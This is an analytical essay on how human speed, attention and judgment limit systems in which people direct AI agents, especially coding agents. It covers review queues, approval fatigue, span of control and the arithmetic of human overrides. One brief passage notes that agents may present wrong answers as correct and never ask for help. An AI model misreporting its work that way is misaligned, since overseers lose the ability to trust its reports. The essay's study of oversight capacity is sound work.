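# Human speed, attention and judgment as the bottleneck in human-AI systems

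## What it means for a human to be the bottleneck

Many people now direct AI systems instead of doing each step of their work themselves. The person can then become the bottleneck, the step whose capacity limits the whole process, so that speeding up the other steps gains little. Most of the examples so far come from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in a large set of usage records.

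*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) describes a developer with three jobs: an interface feature, a server-side bug and some tests. The developer gives each job to a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human input). Partway through, the session working on the bug stops to ask a question, and the developer answers it while the other two continue. When the first session finishes, the developer reviews the new feature and asks for a dark theme. In a company, the developer would usually submit the result as a pull request, a proposed change to a program that is reviewed before it is merged.

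The developer and the three agents form a composite system, meaning a person and one or more AI systems that produce a result together. Treating them as one unit changes what counts as fast or good. If an agent writes a correct fix in four minutes but nobody reads it until the next morning, the composite system is still slow.

By late 2026 the agents in such a composite can take on very large jobs. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, to the programming language Rust in about 14.5 weeks, with human review and 128 pull requests. The agents are still uneven. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

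### Four human roles

The developer in the example does several different jobs, sometimes within the same few minutes.

One way a human can be the bottleneck is as the planner, who sets the goals, divides the work and chooses the next step. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents and asked them to draw how they supervise. A typical plan covered the present situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for, and developers often revised it several times before any code existed. In Thomas Sheridan's older framework of supervisory control, which grew out of autopilots and industrial robots, the supervisor decides what to do and then, as a separate step, translates the decision into commands. With coding agents, the written plan often serves as the command.

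While the agent works, the person may also have to approve single actions. The agent asks for permission to run a command or open a file, and the person agrees or refuses. Afterwards the same person may act as human reviewer, inspecting the finished work and accepting, changing or rejecting it. It is tempting to treat the two as one job called "oversight", but they catch different things. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code that the reviewer later reads. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that care in one job did not carry over to the other. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest the share was 67%, a difference well within chance. (These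 are the developers' own reports of their habits; nobody watched them.)

Last, the person handles exceptions, such as a missing password, an ambiguous instruction, or a failure that the agent cannot get past. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes this in the approver's job. Its scale of five user roles runs from operator, who drives the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only watch the agent or switch it off. When studying bottlenecks, it helps to separate exceptions from approvals, because an exception that nobody handles leaves the agent idle, whereas a careless approval lets the action through.

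The people who build and use an agent partly choose how many of these decisions reach a person. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's builders can design its autonomy separately from its ability, for example by requiring a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Users also differ in how much independence they allow. When Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave the agents they used in 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Two people with the same tools may therefore differ greatly in how many decisions they make themselves.

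### Speed, attention and judgment

A person can hold back a composite through three limits.

Speed is the time that one decision takes. Long and colleagues collect figures comparing agents with people. Coding agents produce roughly 34 to 47 tokens per second (a token is about three quarters of an English word), while an average adult reads about 5. For finished code, an agent produces 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a person reading with full concentration gets through 20 to 40. At that speed, one person would need between 330 and 670 hours to read GitHub's 800,000 lines once. That is 8 to 17 weeks of full-time reading, for a project that took 14.5 weeks in all. A team can split the reading, but checking a line involves much more than reading it.

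Attention is how many things a person can follow at once, and for how long. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel. Eight usually had three sessions going, and most of the group worked with two to four. One developer described handing small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud, so the number depends a good deal on how much attention each session requires. Another, who ran five or six at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Attention also wears out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop looking closely at the requests. It also points out that the same person is trying to get a task done and oversee the system doing it, and that overseeing requires keeping the agent's goal, plan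 and earlier actions in mind at every decision.

Judgment is how often the decision is right. Unlike problems with speed or attention, poor judgment may persist even when the person has more time. A developer with a free afternoon and a single pull request can still approve a faulty change to code they do not understand. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in agent-written code that looked plausible. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion or lack of a warning over other available evidence, makes this worse. A reviewer may see a fault but merge the change because the agent reported success, or overlook a fault because no warning appeared.

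Relaxing one limit can leave another unchanged. Long and colleagues built a tool with a planning screen, a log of each session and a dashboard showing which agent needed the person, and had 16 developers do matched tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tickets (single units of requested work) at a 63% higher rate and supervised on average one more agent at peak. Neither their sense of control nor their sense that they could successfully redirect an agent improved significantly. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement, but the pattern makes sense because a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped but gives little help in deciding whether its code is correct.

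### Two effects on the result

The three limits show up in the result in two ways, and much of the disagreement about human bottlenecks comes from mixing them.

A human bottleneck first affects throughput (the amount of work finished per unit of time) and latency (the time one item takes from start to finish, including waiting). If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each pull request, they can finish 24 in an eight-hour day. If agents produce 60 a day, the backlog grows by 36 every day, and making the agents faster doesn't shrink it. Latency can be high even when the reviewer has time to spare. A pull request that arrives at 6 p.m. and gets its 20-minute review at 9 the next morning takes more than 15 hours.

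A human step nearly always adds some time, though an early correction can save more time than it takes. The step may also improve the result, when the person catches a mistake, or make it worse, when the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Replacing the AI's answer, right or wrong, is called override.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Someone in that position can let the queue grow, or keep it short by looking less closely. So the absence of a queue does not show that the person has stopped being the bottleneck. They may now limit how well the work is checked instead of how fast. This possibility matters for firms like the one studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), where demand for review outgrew capacity.

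### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who call the human a bottleneck may mean either of two things. The strong claim is that a human-AI system can never work faster or better than its human planner. The argument is that everything the agents do follows from the planner's choice of goal and next step, so faster agents only reach the planner's next decision sooner, and a mediocre plan remains mediocre however well they carry it out. The weak claim is that the person limits only the decisions that pass through them, and everything else can run at the machine's speed and quality.

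The strong claim looks wrong about speed if it means that the composite works no faster than the planner would alone. GitHub's port averaged about 11,000 lines per working day and, if its 128 pull requests account for all the lines, more than 6,000 lines per pull request. Toub (2026) wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Each decision covered more work, so the people involved did not have to make decisions thousands of times faster.

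A defender of the strong claim could better reply that hard tasks need more human decisions, so the person is never left with only a handful. Some evidence supports this. In Anthropic's records, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and people also interrupted it more on complex tasks. The agent's most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is part of planning. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that no plan captures everything its author intends, and that the gaps only become visible at review.

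The number of human decisions per task can also change. In Anthropic's internal use between August and December 2025, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Outside the company, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have given up routine approvals and kept the interventions they thought worthwhile. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and they don't show how good the interventions were. Still, a steady fall in human decisions per task is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, though it is consistent with the weak one.

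It is harder to say whether the human planner limits the quality of the result. If the planner can state what success looks like and a test can check it, the agent's solution may be better than anything the planner could have written. Developers also share the planning with AI. In the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer had an AI system draft the plan and another criticise it until the two agreed. The developer then approves a plan that may be better than their own.

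The strong claim is closer to the truth when the person's own understanding is the only available check. Feng and colleagues note that when the material is too complex for users to follow, involving them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. But this applies to the decisions people are involved in, and doesn't imply that the planner's ability limits everything else.

Whether a person working with a narrow but superhuman AI could count as a superhuman system, meaning one that does a whole task better or faster than any person could without AI, depends on which claim is right. Much current AI has such uneven abilities. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) called Anthropic's newest public model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which Mollick defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but found that it falls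 well behind people in important areas of many tasks. If the strong claim is right, adding a person to fill those gaps can never produce a superhuman system, and none will exist until AI does the planning too. Under the weak claim, a person and an AI together could form a superhuman system before then.

A toy calculation shows how. Take a task with 100 decisions, where any single mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent of each other. An expert who gets each decision right 99% of the time completes the task correctly in about 37% of attempts. Now let a narrow AI make 95 of the decisions at 99.9% accuracy and leave the expert the other five. The composite succeeds in about 86% of attempts, far above the expert who planned it. If the AI had to make those last five decisions too, at 90% accuracy, it would succeed only 54% of the time, so the person is well worth having. (All of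 this assumes that the expert leaves the AI's 95 decisions alone.)

Suppose the AI then improves to 99.9% on the last five as well. Alone, it would succeed about 90% of the time. The composite would remain superhuman at 86%, but the person would now be its bottleneck on quality. The argument that competition will remove people depends on comparing the composite with the AI alone, rather than with the unaided human.

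## How a slow human step limits speed and output

The success rates in that calculation don't measure time. The AI may make its 95 decisions in a minute while the expert spends an hour on the other five, in which case making the AI faster would save almost no time.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a person needs ten hours for a job, one hour to decide what to build and nine to write the code. If an AI writes the code 100 times faster, the writing takes a little over five minutes and the whole job takes about an hour and five minutes. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, the job would still take an hour.

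The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, where the part of a program that has to run in sequence soon takes up most of the time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies it to AI-assisted work, with human judgment as the part that nothing speeds up. If the person's share of the original time is $h$ and the rest runs $s$ times faster, then

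$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With $h$ = 10% and $s$ = 100, the speed-up is about 9, and it cannot exceed 10 however large $s$ gets. With $h$ = 1%, it is about 50 and cannot exceed 100. Once the AI is this fast, reducing the person's share helps far more than making the AI faster. In the ten-hour job, doubling the AI's speed again would raise the speed-up from 9.2 to 9.6, while halving the person's share would raise it to nearly 17.

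The formula applies when the job is fixed, the person and the AI take turns, and the person's part takes as long as it did before. The last condition often fails because somebody has to read what the AI writes. If the developer spends two hours checking the code, the job takes just over three hours and the speed-up drops to 3.2.

People with faster machines also tend to take on bigger jobs, as the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988. If the person still spends one hour deciding and the agents work for the remaining nine at 100 times human speed, the composite system does in ten hours what used to take 901, a gain of about 90 times. This assumes that a job 90 times larger needs no more human decisions than the small one did, which is a strong assumption.

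The slow part of a job need not be human. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a main agent hands work to several others at once. The work that determines when the task ends still runs in sequence, so taking the person out would leave a slow part.

### The review queue

A reviewer rarely has just one job to deal with. Pull requests keep arriving, and the delay depends on how much of the reviewer's capacity they use up. In the simplest model of a queue,

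$$\text{mean time in the system} = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

where both quantities are items per day, and the time includes the review itself. Take a reviewer who can handle ten items in an eight-hour day, at an average of 48 minutes each.

| Arrivals per day | Reviewer busy | Mean time per item | Items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
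| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A 19% rise in arrivals, from 8 to 9.5, quadruples the delay, even though the reviewer can still keep up on average. This happens because items arrive in clumps and some take much longer than others. A reviewer can't save idle time on Monday for use on Thursday, and near full capacity there is little spare time to work through a clump.

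The model has one reviewer, who takes items in order and never hurries. Arrivals are random and review times vary widely. If pull requests came at even intervals and each took exactly 48 minutes to review, none would wait for the reviewer until arrivals passed ten a day. Above that rate, the backlog would grow even with such regularity. Agents that all finish overnight would bunch arrivals together even more.

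*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates a year of work by a team of eight developers whose changes must be reviewed before release. Each simulated developer starts a new change after finishing the last, so faster writing sends more changes to the reviewers. When the reviewers had time to spare, AI-written code shortened the time from submitting a change to releasing it by 13%. In the other cases that time grew, sharply so once the reviewers had no spare time left. In the weaker of the two simulated teams, the extra releases were all unplanned repairs. AI agents that took over later stages, such as fixing failed builds, shortened the time to release by 8% to 22%. The results depend on Alenezi's assumptions and can't show how many real teams are close to full capacity, but they show how the same tool could speed up one team and slow down another.

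Reviewers who fall behind can also spend less time on each item. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that review is real only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the time the reviewers have. At 20 items a day, the reviewer in the example would have to cut each review from 48 minutes to less than 24 to keep up, and to about 20 to hold average turnaround to a quarter of a day. *Flow-by-Flow* cites patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The firm that He and colleagues followed instead began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

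Because the curve is steep, a small reduction in the reviewer's load shortens delays a lot. Automatic checks that handled 1.5 of the 9.5 daily items would cut the average time per item from two days to half a day. If a second reviewer took half of the 9.5 items instead, the average would fall to about an hour and a half.

On a shared project, though, extra people also have to coordinate, and in Liang's model this burden is greater when agents multiply each person's output. In Liang's example of a task with 5,000 decisions, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. When AI cuts the human effort per decision to a tenth, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units. Liang chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of these changes matters more than the exact numbers.

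### Weak links

Extra machine work can sometimes make up for a shortage of human review, although Amdahl's law and the review queue both assume that it can't. For example, if an agent runs hundreds of extra tests, the reviewer may be able to read the code less closely.

Economists often describe such cases with a CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

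$$Y = \left(a A^{\rho} + (1-a) H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is what the AI contributes, $H$ is what the person contributes, and $a$ is the weight on the AI's part. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When $\sigma$ is very high, they are nearly interchangeable, like two brands of the same shoe. If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, enough of one input can raise output without limit, but if it is below 1, output has a ceiling for as long as the other input stays fixed.

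Suppose $\sigma$ = 0.25 (so $\rho$ = −3), the weights are equal, and each input starts at one unit. Doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%. Making it unlimited removes the AI's term from the formula and leaves $Y = 0.5^{-1/3}$, or about 1.26, a gain of only about 26%. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first doubling. The maximum gain is sensitive to the elasticity. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, it would be 100%.

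The value of 0.25 comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which fits a more elaborate model to the records of developers on GitHub. In this model, software passes through six layers: lines of code, files, commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines effort at that layer with the output of the layer below. The fitted weight on the lower layer is 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single layer from 26% to 59%.

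But extra code has to pass through five further layers before it reaches a release, and each one reduces the gain. If code becomes unlimited and effort in the higher layers stays the same, the formula from Demirer and colleagues gives only about 9% more releases. If an agent could supply unlimited pull requests, the gain would have only two layers to pass through, and the formula gives about 32%. The gain therefore depends heavily on how far up the process AI can take over. Demirer and colleagues describe their formula as highly stylised, and they fitted it to the effects of autocomplete alone, the one tool that works only at the bottom layer.

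All these ceilings assume that people don't move their effort. A developer who no longer writes code can spend the time on review and design, which can raise the ceiling a lot. In the case with equal weights, consider a developer who used to split the day evenly between writing and reviewing. If AI takes over the writing and all the freed time goes into review, $H$ doubles, and output can reach about 2.5 times its old level instead of 1.26 times. With an elasticity of zero, it would reach exactly 2 times, the same as the ceiling under Amdahl's law when the human share is 50%.

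The computer scientist Murat Demirbas applied Amdahl's law in a blog post also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Demirbas compared the growth in commits with the growth in releases to estimate what share of the work AI speeds up. The estimate was near 35% for each of three generations of tools, which would cap the overall speedup at about 1.5 times. The estimate depends on where one measures the AI's contribution. Using lines of code instead of commits gives about 13% for autocomplete.

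### Span of control

A person can also get more done by directing several agents at once. The number they can manage is their span of control. Researchers who study teams of people and robots call it fan-out, and estimate it from two times:

$$\text{span} = \frac{\text{time an agent runs unattended}}{\text{time each intervention takes}} + 1$$

If an agent runs for 30 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes five minutes, one person can keep seven agents going, with six running while the person deals with the seventh. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the unattended time "neglect time" and use it to measure a robot's autonomy.

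Olsen and Wood tested a close variant of the formula in *Fan-out* (2004). Players competed for prizes by steering up to 18 simulated robots each through mazes to find targets. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles. The average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles.

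Then Olsen and Wood changed the robots' speed. Making robots of middling ability five times faster cut the number a player could keep moving from 4.4 to 1.6, so the total distance covered less than doubled. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots left the total almost unchanged. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner, so it needs the player's help again sooner. Once a person is fully occupied, total output depends on how much work an agent completes per intervention and how long each intervention takes.

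In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou, a chief executive, describes running between five and 20 agents on a busy day, most of them on work other than code. Each finishes within a couple of minutes and needs a decision. Danjou can manage about six on a good day, but with more than that loses track of what each agent was doing and starts approving things unread. Long mechanical jobs need almost no attention, while product and design questions need a decision every few minutes. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the finding that most of the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues ran about three sessions at once.

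The simple ratio is optimistic, because it leaves out the time agents spend waiting. An agent may need help while the person is busy with another one, or the person may not notice that it has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the time each intervention takes. In the earlier example, five minutes of waiting per intervention would reduce the span from seven agents to four. In their simulation of military drones, the predicted span fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones called on the operator only for exceptions, it fell by 36%. (A stalled coding agent is less dangerous than a stalled drone, since it can usually wait without harm.)

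Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots and found signs that people work better below their maximum load. Delays in the review queue also rise steeply well before the reviewer is fully busy, so someone who is busy every minute is probably supervising too many systems.

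### Experts who see only the exceptions

Firms faced this problem long before AI. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, build on a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. In the version they use, workers try every problem first and pass on the ones they can't solve to an expert. If workers solve a share $z$ of problems alone, and each request for help costs the expert a fraction $c$ of the time a worker spends on a problem, one expert can support

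$$n = \frac{1}{c\,(1-z)}$$

workers. Suppose a request costs a tenth of a worker's time per problem. If workers solve 80% of problems alone, one expert can support 50 of them. At 90% the number is 100, and at 98% it is 500. The expert thinks no faster in the last case than in the first, and still the firm handles ten times as many problems.

Ide and Talamàs model firms that can use AI as either a worker or an expert. They assume that computing power is plentiful, so human time is scarce. A person who knows more than the AI can serve as the expert for many AI workers. If the AI knows more, the person tries the problems first and asks the AI for help. No firm in the model makes the less knowledgeable party the expert.

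With a person as the expert, the firm can solve many more problems but no harder ones, because anything the expert can't solve stays unsolved. This limit on difficulty depends on ranking all knowledge on a single scale, so that whoever knows more can solve everything the others can. Current AI is too uneven for that, and a person can direct agents that solve problems the person could not. The result is therefore weaker support for the strong claim about quality than it appears.

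The model also requires workers to recognise the problems they can't solve. An agent that returns a wrong answer as if it were right creates no exception for the expert to handle. A wide span may therefore mean that the agents need little help, or that they don't ask for help when they need it.

### The chief-executive objection

A system can work faster than the person who directs it. A company of 100,000 people gets more done than its chief executive could plan, because chief executives leave nearly all decisions to others. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached the top: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Danjou is also a chief executive but does hold the work back, because almost every piece of it returns for a decision within minutes.

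When the person is the bottleneck, the arithmetic is simple:

$$\text{output per day} = \frac{\text{decisions the person can make per day}}{\text{human decisions per unit of output}}$$

Someone who can make 40 decisions a day finishes two products a day if each needs 20 decisions, and 20 products a day if each needs two. So the strong claim holds as a claim about speed only if something keeps the number of human decisions per unit of output from falling.

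A defender of the strong claim could fairly reply that Sloan delegated to other people, who were also slow. General Motors had thousands of human planners, so its example shows only that no single one of them set the pace. A large project with one person and many agents would be a closer test. Some decisions also stay at the top of any company. As the weak claim predicts, an acquisition that only the chief executive can approve has to wait for the chief executive, while the factories keep running.

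Liang offers a more serious reason to doubt that the number will fall. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, and a constant share of them are novel, meaning the agent can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. The effort for each of these grows in proportion to the task, so a task twice as large takes twice the human effort, however good the agent is. Liang acknowledges that the model assumes this proportionality.

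Even if Liang is right, the strong claim doesn't follow, because human effort can stay proportional to the size of the task while the proportion becomes very small. If one decision in 1,000 needs a person, the composite can make 1,000 decisions for each human one. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent facing the same share of novel decisions cut human effort per decision by more than half. The model rules out Gustafson's kind of gain, where the task grows while human time stays fixed, but for a person with limited time, a small enough proportion is nearly as good.

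For the proportion to fall, agents first have to settle more choices from what the person has already told them. A general instruction can help, since one decision about how a program handles errors may settle hundreds of later ones. But a goal that sounds complete can still leave gaps. In Liang's example, a person asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year but doesn't say whether they would accept one that is legally doubtful or one that collapses after six months. Each gap like this adds an unplanned decision for the person.

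The amount of checking also has to grow more slowly than the amount of work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who has AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then checks only the report. Adding another AI step to this chain adds no extra check, but it makes a failure somewhere in the chain more likely.

Whether a person should check every step or only the final result depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and it starts again whenever the person rejects the result. The whole chain succeeds in 36% of attempts, so the person makes about 2.8 checks per finished piece of work. Checking and repeating each step separately would take about 21. If the agent got only 80% of steps right, checking only at the end would be much worse, taking about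 87 checks per finished piece compared with 25 for checking each step. These figures assume that the person always recognises a bad result and that a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one.

Liang calculates how many steps an agent can take before the chance that it has made no errors drops below 80%. The agent can take four steps at 95% reliability per step, 22 at 99%, and 223 at 99.9%. Liang treats this as slow progress because each further gain in reliability is hard to achieve. Yet going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number of human checks by a factor of ten.

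Agents must also send the right cases to the person. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two AI systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of its cases and the other for 29.6%. A reviewer who can handle ten cases a day could therefore support about 26 cases a day from the first system and 34 from the second.

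Reducing the number of human decisions saves time only if each decision doesn't take proportionally longer. In Anthropic's internal records, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If each intervention took as long as before, the same person could oversee about 64% more sessions. If the remaining interventions were the hard ones, the gain would be smaller and could vanish. A reviewer who gets one 6,000-line pull request instead of 20 small ones makes fewer decisions but may need just as many hours.

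Finally, the organisation must be free to let work through without a human decision. *Flow-by-Flow* deals with fields where errors have serious consequences and where people or the organisations that deploy the AI remain answerable for them, so they can't hand the duty to review to the AI. If a rule requires a named person to approve every item, even better agents can't reduce the number of human decisions below one per item.

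## How human errors affect the accuracy of the combined system

Requiring a person to approve every item takes time and lets that person change any answer. Whether the changes improve accuracy depends on how often the person corrects the AI when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Let the AI be right with probability $a$. Suppose the person corrects a share $c$ of its errors and spoils a share $w$ of its right answers. Then

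$$\text{accuracy of the composite} = a + (1-a)c - aw$$

A person who reviews an AI's answers improves on the AI alone only if $(1-a)c$ is greater than $aw$, where $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $c$ is the share of its errors the person corrects, and $w$ is the share of its right answers the person changes to wrong ones. For example, a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 10% of right answers improves a set of 1,000 answers only if the AI got fewer than 800 of them right.

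| AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 70 | 75% |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 90% | 40 | 90 | 85% |
| 95% | 20 | 95 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 4 | 99 | 89.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The reviewer therefore lowers the combined accuracy once the AI's own accuracy exceeds $c/(c+w)$, which is 80% here. With an AI that is 99% accurate, a reviewer who still corrects 40% of errors must spoil fewer than about 0.4% of right answers to improve the result.

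An organisation could easily miss this loss. The combined system's accuracy rises with each row of the table, so a firm that compares this year's results with last year's sees steady progress. It would find the loss only by measuring the AI alone on the same cases.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The correction and rejection rates below are calculated from those counts. In a study of knee scans, 12 radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors but rejected 20% of its correct answers. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, and the radiologists using it 77%. In a study of colorectal lesions, 21 endoscopists corrected 42% of the AI's errors and rejected 5.5% of its correct answers, which raised accuracy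 from the AI's 73% to 80%. The radiologists corrected a larger share of errors than the endoscopists, but they lowered accuracy because they also rejected a larger share of correct answers. If the endoscopists kept the same rates, they too would lower accuracy once the AI alone was right more than about 88% of the time.

The formula counts all errors equally, though some do far more harm than others. In the last row of the table, the reviewer corrects four errors and spoils 99 right answers, so the review is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than about 25 times as much harm as a spoiled answer. That can happen in software, where merging a security hole may do far more harm than rejecting a sound pull request. A wrongly rejected change also tends to be resubmitted, so part of the harm is lower throughput rather than lower quality.

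### What could keep the person useful

The two rates may change as the AI improves. The share of errors corrected may well fall, because the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. The reviewer may also override less often. But if the reviewer simply halves all overrides, both rates halve and their ratio stays the same. With a 95% accurate AI, the composite in the table would rise from 87.5% to about 91%, still below the AI alone. A reviewer who approves everything adds delay without changing accuracy. To raise accuracy above the AI's own, the reviewer has to get better at telling which answers are wrong.

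In four of the seven clinical studies, doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest another cause. In all four studies, when a doctor's first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, the doctor kept the right one at least 84% of the time. The larger loss came from doctors keeping a wrong first diagnosis when the AI was right, which happened in 59% to 84% of such cases. To do better, they needed to accept the AI's diagnosis more often when it was right, without giving up their own correct diagnoses.

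An AI can make its errors easier to find by stating lower confidence when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested people with several AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and their own unaided judgment.

People have the strongest reason to override an AI when they know something it doesn't. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a normally accurate formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema this evening, but anyone who knows that the person broke a leg this morning should overrule it. The danger is that people see exceptions like this where there are none.

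### When a gain is guaranteed

Complementarity occurs when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues proved that if the AI is the more accurate of the two, and the final decision always follows any answer they agree on, complementarity occurs exactly when correct overrides of the AI outnumber incorrect ones. This override condition doesn't depend on a theory of how people think, but checking it requires knowing the right answers.

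*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) looks for conditions for a gain in accuracy that someone could assess beforehand. It divides a task into kinds of case and assumes that, on each kind, the combined system does no better than the better party and no worse than the worse one. Under this assumption, the person can't add anything if the AI is better on every kind. A gain requires the person to be better on some kinds and to have enough influence over the result in those cases.

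Donahue and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of case. The person's average loss (a measure of error) is 0.75 and the AI's is 0.5. The better party has three quarters of the influence on each kind, and the combined loss is 0.53, slightly worse than the AI alone. With the same averages and influence, but a wider gap between the two parties on each kind, the combined loss falls to 0.45, better than either party alone. Uneven abilities, which current AI has, therefore make complementarity easier. They also proved that whenever complementarity occurs in their model, the combined system does worse than the person alone on at least one kind of case.

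It is tempting to let each party's confidence decide who should have the influence, but this can fail even when both judge their own reliability perfectly. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill, for 20 patients:

- For ten patients, both say 80%. All ten are ill.
- For five, the doctor says 80% and the AI says 40%. Two are ill.
- For the last five, the AI says 80% and the doctor says 40%. Two are ill.

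The human and the AI are both calibrated, meaning that their percentages match how often patients are actually ill. Each says 80% for 15 patients, of whom 12 are ill, and 40% for the other five, of whom two are ill. Alone, each gets 15 of the 20 right. They never both say 40% for the same patient, so following whichever is more confident means calling all 20 ill, which is right only 14 times. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

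Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining calibrated estimates will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The other party can safely override that party's decisions only when it is certain they are wrong, and even 95% confidence isn't enough for a guarantee.

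The theorem covers only rules that use the two estimates and no other information, so it doesn't show that combinations usually fail. A doctor can also look at the patient. Records of how the two parties' judgments relate can help too. In the example, the doctor and the AI disagree on ten patients, most of whom are healthy. Someone who had learned this pattern from earlier cases would call all ten healthy and get 16 patients right in total, more than either party alone.

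Complementarity, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, depends heavily on whether they make different mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions for it based on how their errors correlate, and finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to get the models to make different mistakes from people had little effect.

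People may also mistake shared evidence for a second opinion. If a doctor and an AI both rely on the same blood test, their agreement is weaker support than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who counts such evidence twice. In their model, someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse after seeing the AI's answer, so all the harm comes from combining the evidence incorrectly.

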